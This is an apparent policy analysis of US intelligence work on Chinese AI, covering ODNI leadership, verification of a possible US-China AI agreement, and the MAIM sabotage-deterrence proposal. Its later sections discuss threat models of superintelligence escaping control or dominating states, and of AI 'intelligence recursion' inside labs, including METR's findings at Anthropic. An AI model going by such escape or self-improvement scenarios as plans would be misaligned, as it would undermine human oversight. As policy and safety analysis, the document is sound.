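The order went to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) while its leadership was changing. Six days after signing it, Trump chose Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, as the permanent director. Axios' *Trump picks Jay Clayton for Director of National Intelligence* (2026) reports that Clayton would replace Bill Pulte, who was about to become acting director. Clayton took office on 3 August, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). In his opening statement to the Senate, *Statement of Jay Clayton* (2026), he promised "timely, objective, and independent" intelligence but did not mention AI.

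Two months later, on 4 October, Trump put Clayton in charge of a White House AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026) reports that it will coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead and consult companies, consumers and religious groups. Its other members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) reports that Clayton now leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026) adds that the task force is looking at how existing law can make AI companies behave responsibly, and that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews.

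The work in each job could help with the other. Analysts comparing Chinese and American laboratories need to know about unreleased American models, and few intelligence officials can ask a chief executive about them as easily as Clayton can.

But Clayton is responsible both for winning the AI race and for assessing who is ahead. If analysts find that China is catching up, their report may look like criticism of his task force, or like an argument for going easier on American companies. He may be scrupulous about keeping the two roles separate, but the arrangement would need safeguards under any director. One safeguard would be to let the senior analysts on foreign AI send their assessments to Congress and the task force at the same time.

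The second job may also take up his time. Domestic AI policy produces urgent disputes every week, while section 4(e) has no deadline.

### What gets in the way

American companies have information about Chinese AI that the agencies lack, but the rules on contacting American firms make it hard for analysts to ask for it. The Senate committee says it has "repeatedly heard" of a gap in the government's work with leading AI companies on foreign threats. It wants the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to brief companies and invite them to report what they see, including attempts to copy their models. It also favours faster security clearances for leading AI researchers, or one-time access to particular secrets.

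Anthropic's account of MiniMax's campaign suggests that such reports could be among the best intelligence on unreleased Chinese models. But the committee gave the job to counterintelligence officials, whose priority is to stop the copying. Unless they share the reports with the analysts who study Chinese developers, much of the value will be lost.

Chilukuri (2024), of the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that frontier AI differs from both the Manhattan Project and the arms industry because private companies make most of the decisions and sell mainly to other private customers. These companies can refuse to help. NSPM-11 directs agencies to build "deep, proactive" relationships with them (Government Executive, 2026), but also to end contracts with those that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Nguyen and Horowitz connect the contract provision to the Pentagon's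 dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic also has some of the most detailed records of alleged Chinese distillation, so a complete break could deprive analysts of a good source. The memorandum allows waivers of up to a year and lists sharing threat intelligence as a possible reason for one.

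Agencies are also short of technical staff. NSPM-11 calls for special pay and a "strategic reserve" of outside AI experts. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the reserve as untested and expects trouble with slow clearances, competing private salaries and conflicts over intellectual property. The scale of the clearance problem is uncertain. In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found significant reliability problems in the DNI's data on clearances.

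Some of the pending legislation would make the shortage worse. The House bill would cut off intelligence funding to national laboratories that admit foreigners from countries such as China. Spying is a real risk, but the laboratories could lose scientists who know Chinese research at first hand. The Senate bill would remove the Foreign Languages Program from the law even though the agencies need more people who can read Chinese technical papers. But it would also create a fellowship for intelligence staff to work at technology companies, which is an inexpensive way to learn how a training run works.

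The agencies have plenty of material from open sources but often undervalue it. Analysts work in secure rooms where they usually can't bring a phone, and they may need approval to try a newly released Chinese model. Secret reports also tend to carry more prestige than papers anyone can download, even when the papers are better evidence. DeepSeek released its V3 report for free, but an agent who obtained a copy a month earlier would have seemed very successful. The House bill's measures would help if they led managers to check public sources before asking for secret collection.

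Other provisions could weaken the outside work that such analysis depends on. The Senate bill would bar the use of the DNI's staff budget to support joint analysis by non-profits that receive money from foreign governments other than America's four closest intelligence partners. The House bill would enforce limits on the sensitive images that satellite companies with government contracts can release. If officials applied those limits broadly, researchers might lose pictures of sites like Horinger, and the agencies would lose an independent check on their estimates.

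Political pressure can distort estimates of Chinese AI even when the evidence is good. An official who approved sales of H200 chips would like to hear that China could manage without the chips. Someone seeking money for American data centres would like to hear that China is close behind. Officials defending export controls want evidence that the controls work, but also that China remains dangerous enough to justify them.

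Analysts have recent reason to worry about giving unwelcome answers. In May 2025 Gabbard dismissed the two top officials of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, after the council contradicted the president's claims about a Venezuelan gang. Her office said she was removing politics from intelligence. The 2026 act requires annual surveys of intelligence staff about objectivity, and training in how to report political pressure. The Senate bill would write the agencies' existing standards for analysis into law. These measures may reveal pressure afterward, but they do little to protect analysts who resist it.

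### Does foreign AI deserve priority?

The strongest reason to prioritize intelligence on foreign AI is that the US government already makes expensive decisions with poor information. Export controls, chip sales and the timing of safety rules all depend partly on disputed numbers, such as how many Ascend chips Huawei makes. Better analysis would also cost little compared with an intelligence budget of more than $80 billion, because much of the evidence is public. A few dozen people who could run models, read Chinese papers and question American engineers would be a large improvement.

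Critics can reply that private researchers already do much of this, often in public where others can correct them. Agencies should therefore buy or borrow that work and save their secret sources for what outsiders can't learn, such as a government's plans for its best models or the existence of a hidden project. Those questions matter enough to justify the priority, but answering them requires far fewer targets than section 4(e) covers.

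In the same bill and report, the Senate committee also asks the agencies to give more attention to Chinese aggression against Taiwan, hypersonic missiles, biological threats, foreign scam centres and the war in Ukraine. Agents in Beijing and analysts who read Chinese are scarce, and all of these subjects except Ukraine could compete with AI for some of them. Model testing and open-source research need different skills, so the competition is less serious there. An agency could protect its Taiwan coverage by hiring technical staff for AI and limiting secret collection to a short list of questions.

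A more troubling objection is that the order could help to produce the race it is meant to monitor. Section 4(e) treats foreign AI as a threat, and the memorandum's stated aim is a "decisive and enduring" advantage over every adversary. An analyst who follows those instructions closely will report a new Chinese data centre but may ignore evidence that its chips are idle, or that Beijing is slowing its developers. If American companies then cut testing to stay ahead, and Beijing sees them speeding up, the analyst's original estimate may start to come true. During the Cold War, American fears about missiles and Soviet cybernetics grew from similarly one-sided evidence.

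Supporters can fairly answer that ignorance fed those fears and that better collection ended the belief in a missile gap. But satellite photographs ended it only because analysts circulated lower missile estimates within the government and officials accepted them. Better information about AI will not calm anyone if leaders hear only the alarming parts. The DNI could reduce that risk by asking for evidence of weakness and restraint as well as threats. He could also have analysts put dates and probabilities on their forecasts, then publish how they turned out once secrecy allowed.

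Publicity also has drawbacks. A public order to collect on foreign AI gives Beijing another reason to restrict researchers' travel and keep papers and models at home. Beijing was already worried about losing AI knowledge, so the order probably made only a small difference. A visible campaign to recruit Chinese engineers would do more harm, because it could make ordinary scientific contacts look suspicious and cut off public sources that are more useful than most agents.

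The United States has good reason to give foreign AI high priority, but section 4(e) defines the subject too broadly. It would have been better to follow the Action Plan in focusing on frontier projects and comparing how armies and spies use AI.

### What allies have disclosed

Other governments have said even less about collection. Britain is the most open of them about testing, but its public work doesn't show what its intelligence agencies know about laboratories in Beijing or Hangzhou. Britain's AI Security Institute has examined Chinese models both alone and with CAISI. Its National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, publishes forecasts of how AI will change hacking. In November 2024 the government also announced a laboratory for AI security research that brings GCHQ together with universities.

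South Korea and Taiwan have mostly published warnings about Chinese apps. In February 2025, South Korea's National Intelligence Service accused DeepSeek of collecting too much personal data and giving different answers to sensitive questions depending on the language. That November, Taiwan's National Security Bureau tested five Chinese AI apps and reported similar concerns about data and pro-Beijing answers. Japan's AI Safety Institute has examined capabilities more closely by testing GLM-5.3's hacking skills. All these agencies examined products already available to the public, so their findings are more useful to users than to anyone trying to predict the next model.

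The most useful information these countries hold may be in their companies' records. TSMC knows which customers ordered its dies, and Samsung and SK Hynix know who bought the memory that ended up in Huawei's chips. Section 4(e) covers sharing American findings with allies but does not mention asking for such records in return. The Senate bill would have the DNI work with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand to improve intelligence cooperation with other partners in the Indo-Pacific, which could provide a channel for requesting them. Companies may still hesitate, because a memory maker that helped trace its products to Huawei could also be giving American officials evidence for a case against the company itself.

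## Using intelligence to check an international AI agreement

If the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI, each would want to know whether the other was complying. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent by relying on intelligence to check their first nuclear arms limits for more than fifteen years before either let the other's inspectors onto its missile bases.

### The arms treaties of 1972

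In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty restricting defences against ballistic missiles and an interim agreement freezing the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Both relied for verification on "national technical means", each side's own satellites and sensors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's, and not to impede verification through deliberate concealment. The Soviet Union, which had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, had in effect accepted that American satellites would photograph its missile sites.

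The negotiators limited launchers, which satellites could count, rather than missiles, which could be hidden in a shed. The agreement allowed roughly 1,600 launchers on land for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. A silo takes many months to dig and equip and cannot be moved, so if cloud hid a site on one pass, the satellite would photograph it on a later one. The count did not have to be perfect, because each side had more than a thousand silos and could not gain much from a few extra ones.

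However, the agreement did not limit warheads. Both sides kept fitting several to each missile, and had added thousands by the end of the 1970s without breaking the limit on launchers. A limit on AI chips would have the same gap, because developers keep finding ways to train better models on the same hardware.

Verification became harder when it depended on knowing what a missile could do. The United States used listening stations to intercept the measurements that Soviet missiles radioed back during test flights, and judged from them a missile's size and how many warheads it could release. In the 1970s Soviet engineers began encoding some of these signals. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never took legal effect, banned encoding only where it impeded verification. When American officials complained in the 1980s that the encoding had gone too far, Soviet negotiators asked which measurements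 they needed. The Americans would not say, because the answer would have revealed what they could intercept. The START treaty of 1991 largely ended the argument by banning nearly all encoding and requiring each side to hand over recordings of its test flights. An AI treaty would have to require developers to keep comparable records of their training runs.

Even a breach that satellites can see may take years to settle. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking satellites and did not admit the violation until 1989. A government accused of building an illegal AI data centre could similarly claim the building was for video streaming.

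### What an AI agreement might limit

| Limit | Possible breach | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | A site above the agreed size | Construction, cooling and power equipment, if the site is large |
| Chip stocks | Unreported purchases or production | Some imports, payments and factory activity, but not the total |
| Training compute | A run above an agreed number of operations | Almost nothing, if it takes place in a permitted data centre |
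| Measured capability | A model that scores above an agreed level | Nothing, unless the developer releases the model |

Limits on data centres are the easiest for outsiders to check, but they are the least closely related to what governments fear, since most of what data centres do is harmless. A limit on training compute is closer to the danger, but analysts could estimate a site's computing power correctly and still miss a violation. The hypothetical 100-megawatt site described earlier could exceed a limit of 10²⁶ operations in about 50 days, then go back to answering customers' questions.

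In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and four colleagues doubt that governments could indefinitely prevent developers from reaching a given AI capability, because the number of chips grows and algorithms improve. They think verification could instead give governments time to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before other developers catch up.

### The hard case of a capability limit

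On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a yardstick called perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

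*perplexity = 1 ÷ average probability the model gave to each word that actually came next*

The average is a geometric mean. Models predict tokens, which can be parts of words. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower number is better. A tester has to run the model on text it has not seen before to measure perplexity, and no satellite or customs record could replace that test. Analysts could make a rough guess from the computing power a developer used, since perplexity usually falls as training grows, but the guess would be wrong if the developer had a better training method.

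Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published by Anthropic on 4 December, the company's Jared Kaplan argued that perplexity is easy to game. He also expected its use to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model more dangerous.

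Even with a better test, governments would have to make sure that they were testing the right model and that neither side could steal the other's secrets, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. Some Nvidia chips support confidential computing, which can limit them to running code that both sides have approved and keep the model and the test questions private. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has tried such technology in a pilot with Anthropic. But Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a well-funded state.

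None of this would reveal a model that a government had kept secret. To rule one out, inspectors would need to account for every computing cluster large enough to have trained it. A limit on capability therefore needs most of the checks that a limit on compute needs, plus a trustworthy test.

The OpenAI proposal avoids some of these problems because it concerns companies, which are subject to domestic law and whose employees can complain to a regulator. Its limit would be the hardest of the four to verify between rival states.

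### Three proposals for verification

Wasil and colleagues list ten ways to detect a breach, with precedents for each. Scher and Thiergart start from three things a government might want to confirm: where AI chips are, that known chips are not doing a large training run, and that test results are genuine. Baker and colleagues set a higher standard. They want six largely separate layers of checks, each able to verify compliance on its own when fully built, so that one could fail without making the whole system useless.

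Wasil and colleagues rely most on intelligence. Half of their methods need no permission from the suspected state: remote sensing, informants, energy monitoring, customs data and financial records. They call all of these "national technical means", a broader use of the term than in the 1972 treaties, which did not count informants. Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into following chips from the factory than into searching for secret buildings. Baker and colleagues make intelligence, including agents, hacking and intercepts, one of their six layers, but treat satellite images only as a supplement. They like that a state can start this work alone, but other countries can't easily check its findings, and nobody knows how well it would work. They say less about this layer than about the technical ones, partly because their research is unclassified.

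Under all three proposals, inspectors would also enter data centres. Wasil and colleagues would have them check the chips' serial numbers and activity logs. At chip factories, inspectors could use floor area and the number of lithography machines to estimate the most a plant could produce. At AI companies, they would review code and interview staff. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure the chips stay there. But a state could spread a banned run over several sites, so inspectors might have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. Satellites have not reliably found sites that small, so inspectors would probably learn of them only if the state declared them or an insider revealed them.

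Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a state has described its declared computing truthfully, that this computing follows the rules, that declared sites are doing no other large-scale computing, and that there are no undeclared sites. A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so the whole system is about as reliable as that task. Checking for undeclared sites is the most natural task for agencies that search from outside.

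The third task is essentially bookkeeping. A declared site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how 6.8 million of those hours were used, the remaining 400,000 are about a seventh of what DeepSeek needed to train V3. Gaps of that size would add up to a full V3 training run after seven months, so inspectors could not ignore small discrepancies for long. To check the operator's records, they could repeat a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust.

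The proposals differ most in what they require chips to do. Wasil and colleagues would have chips report their location and any forbidden use. The closest precedent they give for reporting forbidden use is a set of Nvidia graphics chips from 2021 that could detect and restrict mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The precedent is discouraging because Nvidia soon accidentally released software that removed the restriction on one model, and outsiders later defeated it on nearly all the others. A state would have far more resources than the miners, who did this to make money.

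Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler restriction. Inspectors could let chips communicate quickly within a group of, say, 128 but only slowly with anything outside it. The group could still answer customers' questions, because answers are short pieces of text. At 10,000 tokens a second and four bytes a token, it would send out 40 kilobytes a second. To train a model with other groups, it would have to exchange updates for every parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange would be 200 gigabytes and take 58 days at 40 kilobytes a second. Developers can compress the updates, and a real limit would have to be looser than this one, but training needs far more bandwidth than answering questions.

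Baker and colleagues propose using security features inside the chips to log what the chips do. This could give inspectors the most complete information, but each side would have to trust hardware that the other might have tampered with. Beijing already suspects back doors in Nvidia's chips, and Washington would be unlikely to trust logs from Huawei's Ascend chips. As alternatives, Baker and colleagues propose devices that read the traffic between chips and sensors that measure things like power use. After both sides had examined these devices and sensors, inspectors could attach some of them to existing machines.

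| | Wasil and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Five of ten methods | Supports the tracking of chips | One of six layers |
| Inspectors | Visit data centres, chip factories and AI companies | Count chips, install cameras and check workloads | Check declarations and interview staff |
| Chips | Report location and forbidden use | Prove location, with limited outside connections | Log their work, or carry external monitors |
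| Most ready | Satellites, informants, customs and financial records | Physical inspections | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence |
| Least ready | Both chip methods | Most technical methods | Chip features, network taps and sensors |

Wasil and colleagues judge readiness partly by whether governments have used a method in other fields, a standard that favours satellites. Inspectors have long used satellite images to watch nuclear sites, but that does not show that satellites can find a small AI data centre. Scher and Thiergart expect that most technical methods need years of research, although one kind of secure processor, added to existing chips, might take less than two. They argue persuasively that access can often replace technology. If governments wanted an agreement urgently, it would therefore have to begin with in-person inspections. The main gap in all three proposals is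 practical testing, since nobody has shown that these checks would work together against a state determined to evade them.

### The odds of finding a hidden site

Two sums show what intelligence could contribute to the search for undeclared sites. The percentages in both are invented.

Suppose an agency has four independent ways to notice a hidden data centre, such as satellite images, trade records, intercepts and informants. Each has a 20% chance of exposing it in a given year. The site stays hidden only if all four fail:

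*1 − 0.8⁴ = 1 − 0.41 = 0.59*

The agency therefore has a 59% chance of finding the site within a year and an 83% chance within two years. Those chances are much higher than with any one method, and they might deter a government that feared being caught.

The four methods would tend to fail together, because a government that hides its construction well will probably guard its payments and staff well too. Suppose half of all hidden sites are poorly hidden, with a 35% chance of exposure by each method each year, and half are well hidden, with a 5% chance. The average chance for each method is still 20%, but the chance of finding a site within a year falls from 59% to 50%. After five years it is 82%, compared with 99% if the methods were independent, and nearly all the sites still undetected are well hidden ones. If the four methods always succeeded or failed together, using all four would be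 no better than using one.

The search may also take too long. If the chance of exposure is spread evenly over the year, four independent methods have only a 22% chance of finding the site during a 100-day training run. Construction takes much longer and is easier to see, so agencies would do best to look for sites before they open.

The second sum concerns false alarms. Suppose a country has 10,000 industrial sites, and five of them hide an AI data centre. A screening program catches 90% of the hidden ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

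*real finds = 5 × 0.9 = 4.5*

*false alarms = 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100*

Because hidden sites are so rare, only about one flagged site in 23 is real, even though the program is right about 99% of the time. If the agency ran a second, independent screen of the same quality on the flagged sites, about four real sites would remain for every false alarm. But both screens may flag the same innocent places. An aluminium smelter, for example, uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat, so it could look suspicious in both power data and infrared images.

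Inspectors could not simply visit every flagged site. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At that rate, inspecting about 105 sites would take almost six years. Those inspections were also of military sites covered by the treaty, and a government would probably object far more to foreigners inspecting a hundred ordinary factories.

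### What inspectors and insiders add

In 1992 North Korea let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) into its nuclear complex at Yongbyon. It had declared separating a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so more than once. American satellite images showed two undeclared sites nearby that appeared to store waste from the work. The images could not have revealed how often North Korea had separated plutonium, and the inspectors needed help to know where else to look.

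AI inspectors would have weaker evidence than nuclear inspectors, who can learn plutonium's history from its composition, because an operator can alter a computer log. The proposals therefore focus heavily on repeating declared work and measuring power use. Inspectors also depend on the host government's cooperation, but intelligence agencies can keep monitoring a country after its government refuses access. North Korea refused to let inspectors into the two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

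Wasil and colleagues also suggest short-notice inspections like those in the chemical weapons treaty, which lets members demand access to a suspected site. No member used that right in the treaty's first 25 years. A wrong accusation is embarrassing, and the accused state may respond by demanding an inspection in return. An AI treaty would probably work better with a quota of routine visits, which states could use without accusing anyone.

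Staff know what a facility has been used for, while inspectors may misunderstand it even when they visit the right building. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewarding informants as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, by paying them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. It paid three people a total of $83 million for reporting that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. An engineer who informed on a secret state project would need protection as well as money, and perhaps a new country to live in.

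Whether insiders report a secret site depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are, as Baker and colleagues note. If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance a year of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it in a given year is 87%. At a tenth of that rate, the chance is 18%. Even the lower rate may be too high for a closed state, since Biopreparat kept its scale secret for some fifteen years with a much larger staff. Many of its staff did not know what their work was for, but an AI project could employ far fewer people. DeepSeek's V3 paper credits only 197.

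Regular interviews could improve the odds that someone will talk. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors speak to staff in person, since a government can block secret channels between them. Interviewing everyone would also avoid singling out anyone who wants to talk. The interviews would have to be private, and the government would have to allow them.

### Showing proof without exposing a source

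A government that finds a breach has to persuade others that it is real. Wasil and colleagues point out that secret evidence is a poor basis for open discussion between states. But releasing it may show the violator how to avoid detection next time. The United States faced this problem when it refused to say which Soviet missile signals it needed.

Governments sometimes disclose intelligence despite the drawbacks. In February 1993, the United States showed the IAEA's governing board satellite images of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, and the board demanded access to the sites. Ten years later, US Secretary of State Colin Powell played intercepted conversations and showed satellite images to the UN Security Council as proof that Iraq possessed banned weapons. Iraq had no stockpiles of them, and a key informant had lied. The North Korean images were more persuasive because inspectors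 had already found a discrepancy themselves.

Publicly available evidence can often replace secret evidence. An agency that learns about a site from a human source can buy a commercial satellite image of it and publish that instead. Private researchers have used such images to show tunnelling at China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. But even a sharp image of an AI data centre would not prove that a banned training run had taken place inside.

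Pictures would be much more useful if states had to declare every large AI data centre, because an accuser would then only need to show that an undeclared one existed, not what it was doing. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so governments have accepted the risks of disclosing sensitive sites before.

An agency could also pass its lead to inspectors and let them collect fresh evidence, much as American investigators do in smuggling cases. This only works if the inspectors are independent. In the 1990s American intelligence used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, and press reports in early 1999 badly damaged the inspectors' reputation. China would have good reason to suspect similar spying if American officials kept suggesting which of its data centres to visit.

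How much proof a government needs should depend on what it wants to do. When the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation first, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the suspected computers and, finally, partial penalties. A government needs little proof to ask a question privately, though asking warns the suspect. It would need much more proof to impose sanctions, and even more to carry out sabotage.

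### American and Chinese talks at the end of 2026

The United States and China, the two countries that would matter most to an international AI agreement, have agreed to talk about AI but not to any limit that either could verify. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that they agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to hold new AI safety talks. Former American officials told him that the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. China can presumably learn about American AI in the same way.

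On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the United States and China alert each other to AI incidents. Chip export controls were not part of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry said that the first AI dialogue had taken place within the trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The trade talks were a convenient place to start, but trade negotiators are unlikely to know much about verifying arms agreements.

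President Trump and President Xi approved the alert channel and further talks when Xi visited Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

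Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

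The US and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the main guardrail Bessent described afterwards was that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. The promise is sensible, but intelligence agencies would find it extremely hard to check. A satellite can detect a missile launch but can't show whether an officer considered the decision or merely approved what a computer recommended. To find that out, agencies would need an insider, an intercepted order or the software itself.

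The alert channel is easier to assess. If American agencies learned of a serious Chinese incident that Beijing had not reported, they would know that the channel was failing, although raising it with Beijing might expose their source. The exchange of testing methods could be more useful in the long run, because the two sides cannot limit what models can do until they agree on how to measure it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when tariffs will be the main unresolved issue between them.

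## Deterrence proposals that depend on detecting a rival's AI project

States that cannot agree on limits to AI might restrain one another with threats instead. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, proposed a way to do this. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They were worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. They argued that if one state seemed close to building it, rivals would sabotage the project, and that fear of sabotage would discourage states from racing to build it. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

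### The argument step by step

Hendrycks later defended the proposal with a colleague, Adam Khoja. As Hendrycks and Khoja present it in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), the argument has roughly five steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate all others, perhaps by making their nuclear weapons useless. It could also lose control of the system and endanger everyone.
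2. Other states understand this and would not trust a promise of peaceful use.
3. They would therefore rather sabotage the project than let it succeed.
4. They are able to, because AI companies have weak security and depend on large data centres and fragile supply chains.
5. A state that expects sabotage will avoid the most threatening kinds of development, or negotiate limits that both sides can check.

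Oscar Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* gives rough odds for a similar argument, in which the United States leads and China watches its progress. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, there is a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. These figures are one person's guesses, but they imply about a 25% chance that all three steps happen, even though each step is more likely than not.

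The third step also depends on intelligence. Before a government can sabotage a dangerous project, it has to detect the project, recognise the danger and work out whose it is, all in time to act. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that one nuclear power would attack another over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would be much more likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very rapidly. Foreign analysts, as well as the project's engineers, would have to be able to see this clearly.

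### Seeing the project

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that large data centres are hard to hide, since satellites show them clearly. But this advantage may not last. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence by sabotage to be temporary because hardware and algorithms keep improving. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres may already be poor measures of progress, as DeepSeek's R1 showed.

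Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves and each generation builds a better one. Such a project might not need a new building. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a server with eight H800 chips generated about 14,800 tokens a second when running its models. At that speed, 10,000 AI systems doing research at 100 tokens a second each would need 68 servers, or about 540 chips. A larger model might need ten times as many, and the systems' experiments would need far more. But a leading developer already has those chips, and from above, a data centre doing this work would look the same as one answering customers' questions.

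### What METR found inside Anthropic

A recent study of Anthropic shows how much can change inside a company without any outward sign. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the research group METR sent staff there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to interview about 15 employees and examine internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

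A foreign agency with a perfect count of Anthropic's chips would have missed this. It could have noticed that the company's released models were improving faster, but not whether the cause was AI, better ideas from people, or training aimed at the tests. Even METR's estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central figure of 1.9 times the old pace, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A rival might ignore a speedup at the low end, where a year's work produces about 13 months of progress at the old pace, but panic at one at the high end, where it produces about 35 months.

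According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers. Much of that material also had several plausible interpretations, so a spy who stole all of it might still not understand it.

Public statements can mislead too, even when they are roughly true. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models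 posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If people with inside access cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, a foreign government has little chance of doing so.

Outsiders can learn something about an AI project from limited information. Anthropic disclosed that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) inferred from that figure alone that AI coding tools had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with this inference, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. The inference also depends on a figure that Anthropic could have withheld.

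Rapid progress is not a reliable sign of recursion either. Mythos Preview was much more capable than the earlier trend suggested, but according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It withheld the details as sensitive. A foreign analyst watching the scores might easily have concluded that Anthropic's AI was improving itself. The opposite mistake is also possible, because AI can greatly speed up research while people remain in charge. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking this.

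### Knowing whose project it is

Wildeford and Delaney list clear attribution as one of the strengths of nuclear deterrence that MAIM lacks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the fear of sabotage can deter a developer even if nobody could prove who did it. They are right that the saboteur need not be identified, but the government ordering the sabotage still has to know whose project it is attacking. Chinese companies rent large amounts of computing power in Malaysia from American cloud providers. An attack on such a site, meant to stop a Chinese model, could damage an American company's property in a third country while the model runs somewhere else.

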